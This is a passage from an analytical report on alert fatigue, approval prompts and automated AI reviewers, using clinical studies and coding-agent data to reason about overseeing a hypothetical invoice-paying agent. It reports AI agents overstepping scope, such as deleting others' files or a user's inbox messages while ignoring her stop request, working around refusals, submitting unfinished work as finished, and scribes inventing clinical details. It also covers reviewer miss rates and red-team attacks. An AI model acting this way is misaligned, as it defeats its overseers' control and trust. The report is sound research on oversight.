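An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), did find a decline in responses among 178 physicians whose record system prompted them to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's trade-press report, *Study*, the physicians initially responded to about half of the alerts. The rate dropped by 2.7% in each two-week period, then levelled off, and was still 35% in week 36. These alerts asked for help with research, which may be easier to put off than a patient's own care.

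Research at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggests how to reconcile the two results. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) tracked one depression alert across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and it didn't block the physician's work. For well over a year, physicians responded to a steady 50% to 60% of these alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert declined gradually over the following months, although the alert had not changed.

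The total number of alerts a physician had recently seen was the strongest predictor of whether they responded. Physicians in the top quarter, who had seen more than 720 alerts of all kinds in the previous 90 days, had 62% lower odds of responding than those in the bottom quarter, who had seen fewer than 125. Those in the second-lowest quarter responded slightly more than those in the lowest. Murad and colleagues adjusted for differences such as specialty and how ill the patients were, but the study was observational, so it can't establish that seeing more alerts caused physicians to respond less.

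The decline can also take a long time to appear. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million drug alerts at a hospital in Seoul through the first 18 months of a new record system. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and required no answer. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, leaving the order as it was. The override rate began to climb more steeply after a year, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. A company that tested its agent's alerts for only three months would have missed that later increase.

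Some alerts keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Its figures show that clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these warnings every year from 2020 to 2024, even as the number rose from 232 to 612 a year, which is still very few for a health system. Clinicians accepted about 96% of the warnings when the patient had no earlier prescription for this type of painkiller, but 40% when the patient had one. Their response seems to have depended on whether the warning told them something new.

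Together, these studies suggest that people tire more of the whole stream of alerts than of any particular alert. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for desensitisation, but it comes mostly from observing doctors rather than from experiments.

### How many alerts people override

Override rates in recent hospital studies are very high. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The override rate was 81.3% for all interruptive alerts at the hospital, which stop users' work until they respond.

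Fewer than 10% of the allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts on these grounds.

Yet prescribers did not respond much more to the stronger alerts. They overrode 98.8% of those about a drug the patient had no record of receiving, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction could be life-threatening. This looks more like habit than judgement, a possibility Masud and colleagues also raise. Doctors at the hospital told them that they often expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them.

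A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the trouble. Staff at the Mayo Clinic received 3.7 million interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. One of them reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and it appeared if a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff overrode it 99% of the time. Paying more attention to it would not have helped, because the doctor could do nothing useful in response.

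Monitors in intensive care produce even more alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about one every minute and a half. Of these, 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false. But a valid alarm may still require no action, as when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning staff need to intervene within a set time to keep the patient from getting worse. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms in earlier studies were not actionable or not clinically relevant.

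The invoice company would need to make the same distinction. An alert that a bill is 3% above the purchase order may be accurate but useless to a clerk who knows that this supplier adds a fuel charge every winter. If the company counts only inaccurate alerts as false, it will overestimate how useful its alerts are.

### Why an override may be correct

If most alerts are irrelevant, people are right to override most of them. Someone has to check the alerts against the facts to find out how often this is true.

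*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of the Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

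They look worse on the 28 relevant alerts, of which they overrode 15, more than half. They could evidently tell the alerts apart to some extent, because they overrode about 96% of the irrelevant ones. The overrides of relevant alerts are hard to see in the overall figures because so few alerts were relevant.

The sample was small, and the reviewers often disagreed before reaching a consensus. Park and colleagues also chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figures don't describe all alerts at the hospital. As a rough guide, though, suppose the invoice clerk acts on 13 out of 28 real alerts, as these doctors did. The detector catches 95% of faults, but the clerk would act on only 44% of all faults, or about 18 of the month's 40.

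Software logs can also make people look more responsive than they are. The hospital's log counted 182 cases as accepted, but the reviewers found that doctors had overridden the alert in at least 155 of them. Many doctors had removed the order and then entered the same prescription again. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it counted a cancelled payment as a success without checking whether the clerk paid the same bill an hour later.

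Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. For alerts about drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. Only five of the studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

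Few researchers measure whether people respond to alerts appropriately. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. By this standard, a 99% override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, because the rate could have been 99% from the start and nearly all the overrides could have been appropriate.

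### When an aid is worse than none

People may perform worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%, according to research by Wickens and Dixon cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). One reason is that people often keep relying on a flawed aid to save effort for other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into near-circles and near-ellipses, with advice that was right 82% of the time, right 50% of the time or absent. The students were slower to reach correct answers with the 50% advice than with none. The 82% advice did not make them significantly faster.

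The 70% threshold does not apply directly to the invoice agent's alerts. In the experiment, the aid gave an answer for every shape, and its reliability was the share of answers that were right. By that measure, the invoice detector is 98% reliable, because it correctly passes over nearly all the sound actions. A detector that never produced an alert would be 99.9% reliable, even though it would catch no faults. Measured on alerts alone, the invoice detector's reliability is 4.5%, far below the threshold, but the clerk would still find faults much faster by checking the alerts than by reading invoices at random.

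An alert shows the clerk where to look, while the aid in the experiment gave students an answer. Checking a wrong alert takes the clerk half a minute, but a wrong answer can lead the clerk to change a correct booking. The threshold is therefore more relevant to alerts that come with a proposed correction, especially if the clerk can accept it with one click.

### Why organisations keep poor alerts

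Hospitals that know doctors override nearly every alert could switch more of them off, but they rarely do. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about why. Those who decide on alerts said they would rather have too many than too few. A missed warning can lead to a safety incident or a citation from a regulator, while an unnecessary one takes up a few seconds of each doctor's time. Adding a pop-up is also easier than changing how people work.

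The two groups also judged alerts differently. A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time, whereas clinicians complained about false positives that led them to ignore alerts. Committees were reluctant to add alerts but rarely retired old ones, and they had no regular way to hear from the people who received the alerts. Only 22 of about 450 people the researchers contacted took part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

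Before launching an alert, the hospital ran the rule silently for a few weeks and recorded when the alert would have appeared. The invoice company could do the same with little effort. Two weeks of silent running would show that the detector produces 42 alerts a day, before the clerk has learned to dismiss them.

### From hospitals to agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare faults. The invoice detector's 4.5% is close to the 7.3% that Park and colleagues found in the emergency department. A vendor's claim of a 95% hit rate therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know the false alarm rate and how often the agent goes wrong.

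Repeated alerts are likely to be a problem for agents too. A detector that doesn't store the clerk's answers will flag the same haulier's fuel charge every month. Storing each answer and suppressing later alerts of the same kind would stop the repeats, but this is riskier for payments than for prescriptions. A patient who has tolerated a drug before will probably tolerate it again, while a fraudster may choose a supplier precisely because the company trusts it. The company could safely suppress repeats about fuel charges and still want an alert for every change of bank account.

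The findings on volume suggest that the company should count the alerts a clerk receives from all systems combined. If Murad and colleagues' results carry over, adding a second agent could make the clerk less responsive to the first one's alerts. The first agent's records wouldn't show the cause, and the change might take months to become visible. Approval prompts take up the same attention, although the agent has to wait for an answer to those.

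Other differences could make agents' alerts easier or harder to handle. A doctor gets a drug alert while treating the patient and often knows at once whether it matters. The invoice clerk gets an alert about a bill they have never seen, and may have to open the order and the supplier's history to judge it. If this takes five minutes instead of half a minute, the 42 alerts take three and a half hours a day. But a language model could attach the relevant lines from the order and explain what looks wrong, which most hospital rules cannot do. The hospital studies don't show whether such explanations would keep people responsive or just lead them to accept more false alerts.

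They also don't cover what happens when the monitored system improves quickly. If the company switches to the model with a tenth as many errors but keeps its detector, the clerk still gets about 40 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in 210 is real. The clerk then has to recognise roughly one real alert a week among about 200 false ones.

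## Approval prompts and the automated reviewers replacing them

Unlike an alert, an approval prompt stops the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action, so the person can prevent harm as well as notice it. But people who answer dozens of prompts a day approve nearly all of them, and software companies have begun to let a second AI model decide instead. The best data on both approval prompts and automated reviewers come from coding agents.

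### What a prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user sees the command and can allow it, refuse it, or turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

To answer an approval prompt well, the user has to know what the command will change and whether the task calls for it. The text of the command may not show either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script.

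*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes showing the approver a command's effects. The software first runs the command in a container, a sealed-off environment with no network access, and reports what happened. If the approver blocks the command, the software rolls the container back. This suits commands that change files, but a payment takes effect at the bank, so the company can't test it this way. The company could still put the relevant facts in the prompt. "Pay Harlow Freight $4,120" looks routine, but showing the new account number next to the old one would give the clerk a reason to phone the supplier.

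A refusal can be ambiguous too. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests from a coding agent while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password. With a simple "deny" button, the user can't specify which one they mean.

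A background agent often has nobody available to approve its actions. When Claude Code runs unattended and its owner has not chosen a permission mode, the software blocks any action that needs approval unless the owner has arranged approval in advance, for example with a standing rule. The invoice agent could instead save its work and wait for the clerk, but a payment due at midnight might then be late.

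### Users approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

As with doctors' overrides, the high approval rate for commands doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Many rejections of plans may be ordinary revisions rather than responses to mistakes, because the option for rejecting a plan also lets the user say what to change. But the rejections suggest that users read plans. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and the user can compare it with what they wanted.

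Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people out. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". Adding prompts to make an agent safer may therefore lead users to switch them off altogether.

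In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code later doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to get through.

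### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

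The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. If both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A person who clicks through prompts in this way would add almost nothing as a second check.

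The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. They may have cared more about finishing the session than about protecting the machine. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that performed so well, and its research contractor collected the data. The results don't include how many safe commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

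People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached.

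The low-prevalence effect would predict some of this difference, because more than a third of the actions overstepped, while the testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Participants also answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language. But the overstepping was also milder than the planted command. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many owners would welcome. So the 60% doesn't show that real users catch more dangerous commands than the testers did.

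In a second group, a model reviewed each action and passed ten of the 18 to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. The model's warnings didn't make participants any stricter. They still approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. This group blocked only 40% of the overstepping. They approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the limits were already in place, but Yan did not test this. Some participants also joined this group through later recruitment rather than random assignment.

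### How people decide when to look

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default.

About 77% of respondents check a request more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when the request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access. Whatever the task, 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the machine.

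Familiarity and deadlines weaken these habits. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, had the agent write it, then tested and shipped it without reading it.

People also oversee agents in ways other than approving actions. In the survey, 69% interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits beforehand, while 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. The owner of a background agent can seldom interrupt it, so oversight depends more on the limits and the final check.

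These accounts are self-reported, and 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. They may do so when a request looks risky, but that would not help them catch a fraudulent payment of the usual size to a familiar supplier. Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A clerk who has approved forty payments in a row may just be tired, and an agent that learned from this to stop asking would remove the check when it was already weak.

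### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. The software first applies any rules the user has written, then allows most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder. The reviewer checks most of the remaining actions.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a result, such as a web page, can't reach the reviewer. But without the results, the reviewer also loses information it might need. If the agent cancels job 123, for instance, the reviewer may have no way to tell whose job that is.

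The review has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower, more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

The reviewer looks for actions that could destroy data, send it outside the organisation, weaken security or affect other people's work. It then checks whether the user authorised that particular action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete versions of the code on a shared server. The action fits the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the reviewer should block it.

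When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. An unattended run may have no user to ask. The engineering account describes ending such a run, but under the current rules in *Permission modes*, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. An invoice agent that worked this way could leave a bill unpaid and finish the rest of the day's work, and the clerk would know only if the agent's report mentioned it.

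A false alarm is less of a problem here than in an alert system, because it usually takes up the agent's time instead of the clerk's. The reviewer can therefore be useful even if only a small share of its blocks are correct.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses its reviewer more sparingly. Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what it can reach, and the reviewer judges only actions that would cross those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

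Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can see results from earlier tool calls and occasionally look things up itself, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. After a refusal, the software instructs the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. If the agent complies, this addresses the complaint of the developer whose agent kept going.

Automated review has since spread beyond coding. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, the company announced that automated review would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, it is also the default in a version of the company's browser assistant. The guide advises users to stay close, or to consider switching back to manual approval, when the work involves money, messages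 sent in their name or important files, all of which are part of an invoice agent's work.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by agents its staff were using. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, but both stages together blocked only 0.4%. If the reviewer checked all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily actions, adding the second stage would reduce false blocks from about 170 a day to eight.

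The second stage also makes the system miss more dangerous actions. The engineers collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the full system missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The engineers say auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

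Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had not seen. Among these unseen attacks, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure slightly overstates the improvement because Anthropic had worked on some of the attacks, but the reviewer also improved on the unseen ones.

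Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, auto mode could have a lower rate without being safer if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

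Anthropic commissioned another test of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But similar attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the company's latest models with permission checks off, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer.

OpenAI's results are broadly similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that its reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. They warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee and say it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

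A miss rate of around 10% can still add up over repeated attempts. Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a software developer's commentary, accepts that the reviewer is better than constant prompts but notes that it missed 11% of planted commands. If an agent attempted ten such actions over a year and the reviewer's errors were independent, the chance of it blocking all ten would be only 31% (0.89 to the power of 10). Willison wants more independent evidence and would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach.

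### When the agent and the reviewer share a mistake

A second check adds protection only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. An agent and its reviewer work from the same instructions, and they may come from the same vendor or even use the same model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much this overlap matters with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

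The test tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but it proposes deleting a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approves. Across the three products, reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions.

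The reviewers erred mostly because they lacked information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same 132 actions, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of them and blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. One missed far fewer bad actions, but only because it refused to give verdicts and the software treated each refusal as a block.

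The added rules helped the agents too. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules written down, none proposed an action that went too far.

The same thing could happen at the invoice company. Suppose everyone in the office knows that the finance director must see any bill over $5,000, but the agent's only instruction is to "pay approved invoices". If the agent schedules a payment of $8,000, the automated reviewer will compare it with that instruction and find nothing wrong. A clerk who read the approval prompt would know that the director had to see the bill first.

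The miss rates measured with and without the rules differ far more than those of the two vendors:

| Test | Share of bad actions the reviewer allowed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic: Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 54–93% |
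| Yang and colleagues: rules written down | 8–26% |

The ambiguous tasks are a harsh test, and real requests may be less ambiguous. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier outside test in which Anthropic's reviewer missed up to 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside what it reviews. The written rules were also unrealistically complete, because Yang and colleagues derived them from the correct answers. An office's own rules would probably have gaps. When participants in Yan's experiment could write rules, they mostly asked to decide later.

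Even a complete rule doesn't settle every case. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules written down, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations often mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company that wants a rule to be absolute would have to enforce it some other way.

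### Who watches the reviewer?

An automated reviewer also works out of sight. In Claude Code, a blocked action normally produces a notification and appears in a list the user can open, but nothing appears when the reviewer wrongly allows an action. Users are therefore more likely to complain about false blocks than about misses, and a vendor that relied on complaints would be under pressure to make the reviewer more lenient.

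The main reply is that an automated reviewer is much easier to test than a person. A company can run it on a thousand known dangerous actions overnight and repeat the test the next week, and the reviewer won't get tired or learn what to expect. OpenAI's engineers also track how often their reviewer approves and refuses actions and how often users overrule it. They would investigate a sudden change, but a stable refusal rate doesn't show that the reviewer is refusing the right actions.

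Test results can also go out of date. The engineering account gives error rates for a reviewer that ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, but by the time of *Permission modes* the default model was Sonnet 5. The vendor can make such a change without any action by the agent's owner, who would need to repeat the test each time to know whether the old figures still applied.

### Limits that need no judgement

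Sandboxes and fixed denial rules avoid some of these problems because they apply the same limits throughout, without anyone having to judge each action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's network policy for its own staff, which allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

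However, Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs its own configuration, and many useful tasks need network access. If the sandbox gets in the way too often, users may switch it off, just as they do with prompts.

A denial rule forbids a particular kind of action. In Claude Code, such rules apply even in the mode that turns off nearly all other checks. An instruction given in conversation is weaker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. Claude Code's reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it has to find those words in the transcript each time, and they may disappear if the software shortens a long transcript. A denial rule stays in the settings, though it may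 block only a particular wording of a command and miss other commands with the same effect.

Companies that use automated review often limit what it can approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three satisfied customers, describes engineers who forbid the most dangerous deletion commands. One manager does not let the reviewer approve messages to other people, and another engineer goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live systems.

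The invoice company can't forbid payments, but it can restrict them. The bank could reject any payment to an account not on the supplier list, and the company could deny the agent permission to change the list. The company might also cap payments to recently added accounts at $2,000 a day in total. If a fraudulent account got onto the list and nobody noticed for twenty working days, the loss through that account could not exceed $40,000, however badly the agent, the reviewer and the clerk performed. A daily limit for each supplier would also stop the agent from getting around a limit on single payments by splitting a bill into two payments on the same day.

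These limits would not stop a wrong account code or a transposed digit in a small bill. An automated reviewer like those Anthropic and OpenAI describe might miss these errors too, because it mainly checks permission and risk, and the agent has permission to enter bills.

The company could then keep approval prompts for changes to the supplier list. If two suppliers a week change their bank details, the clerk would get about eight prompts a month, compared with 4,000 if every payment needed approval. Fewer prompts would help, but Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so the clerk should phone the supplier about each change, using a number the company already had.

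## Checking finished work, samples and planted errors

Even with limits, alerts and approval prompts, the agent will put some bills under the wrong account code. The company can find those mistakes only by checking finished work, the usual safeguard when nobody watches the steps.

Some of the most detailed data on this kind of review comes from medicine, where ambient AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the note. The clinician must then read, correct and sign it. Clinicians are better placed to check this work than most owners of background agents are, because they were in the room and heard what the patient said. The invoice clerk, by contrast, may see a bill for the first time when checking it.

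### A clean result can hide a bad process

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a short code change that has passed its tests. The reviewer can't tell from this whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters or whether the agent would get the same result if it ran again. In a set of 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted finished work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks.

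A correct result can come from a bad process. Suppose the invoice agent books a haulier's bill under freight because it did so last month, without opening the purchase order. The booking is right, and a reviewer would pass it. When the haulier later bills for storage, the agent takes the same shortcut and wrongly books that bill under freight too.

Scribes make a similar mistake. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes and found that two wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one case the clinician said aloud that they could not examine the patient, but the note had an examination section describing the rash. The description might match what the patient reported, but a later reader would give it more weight, believing a clinician had seen the rash.

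### What the scribe trials measured

Hospitals adopted scribes mainly to reduce paperwork and burnout, and the randomised trials mainly measure those. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving per scribed visit may have been larger. Both scribe groups reported less work exhaustion, but for Nabla the difference could have been due to chance.

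At the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners started using an AI scribe in three waves, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day after the researchers excluded extreme values. Professional fulfilment rose, but not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. A third randomised trial, cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes with two scribes.

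A much larger observational study points to similar savings. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such modest savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

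These benefits are still uncertain. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found that a new study could plausibly show no reduction in burnout, and it rated the evidence on time savings as low certainty.

Time savings are ambiguous evidence about oversight, because a clinician who signs notes without reading them saves the most time. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians reported in a survey that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". The Wisconsin researchers had random samples of notes graded for quality. Neither method measures how many errors clinicians missed before signing.

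*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports editing times from one emergency network. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the median was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, a difference that was not significant. The clinicians were evidently still working on their notes, but editing time doesn't show whether they compared the draft with what the patient had said.

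### What scribes leave out and make up

Fox and colleagues gave their three scribes the same 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some written for the study, and collected 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models then tried to refute the 5,898 most important, a third settled disagreements, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians separately checked small samples of the remaining errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld 12 of 12.

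In one note, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which explains some invented names and dates. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The study also has no clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits.

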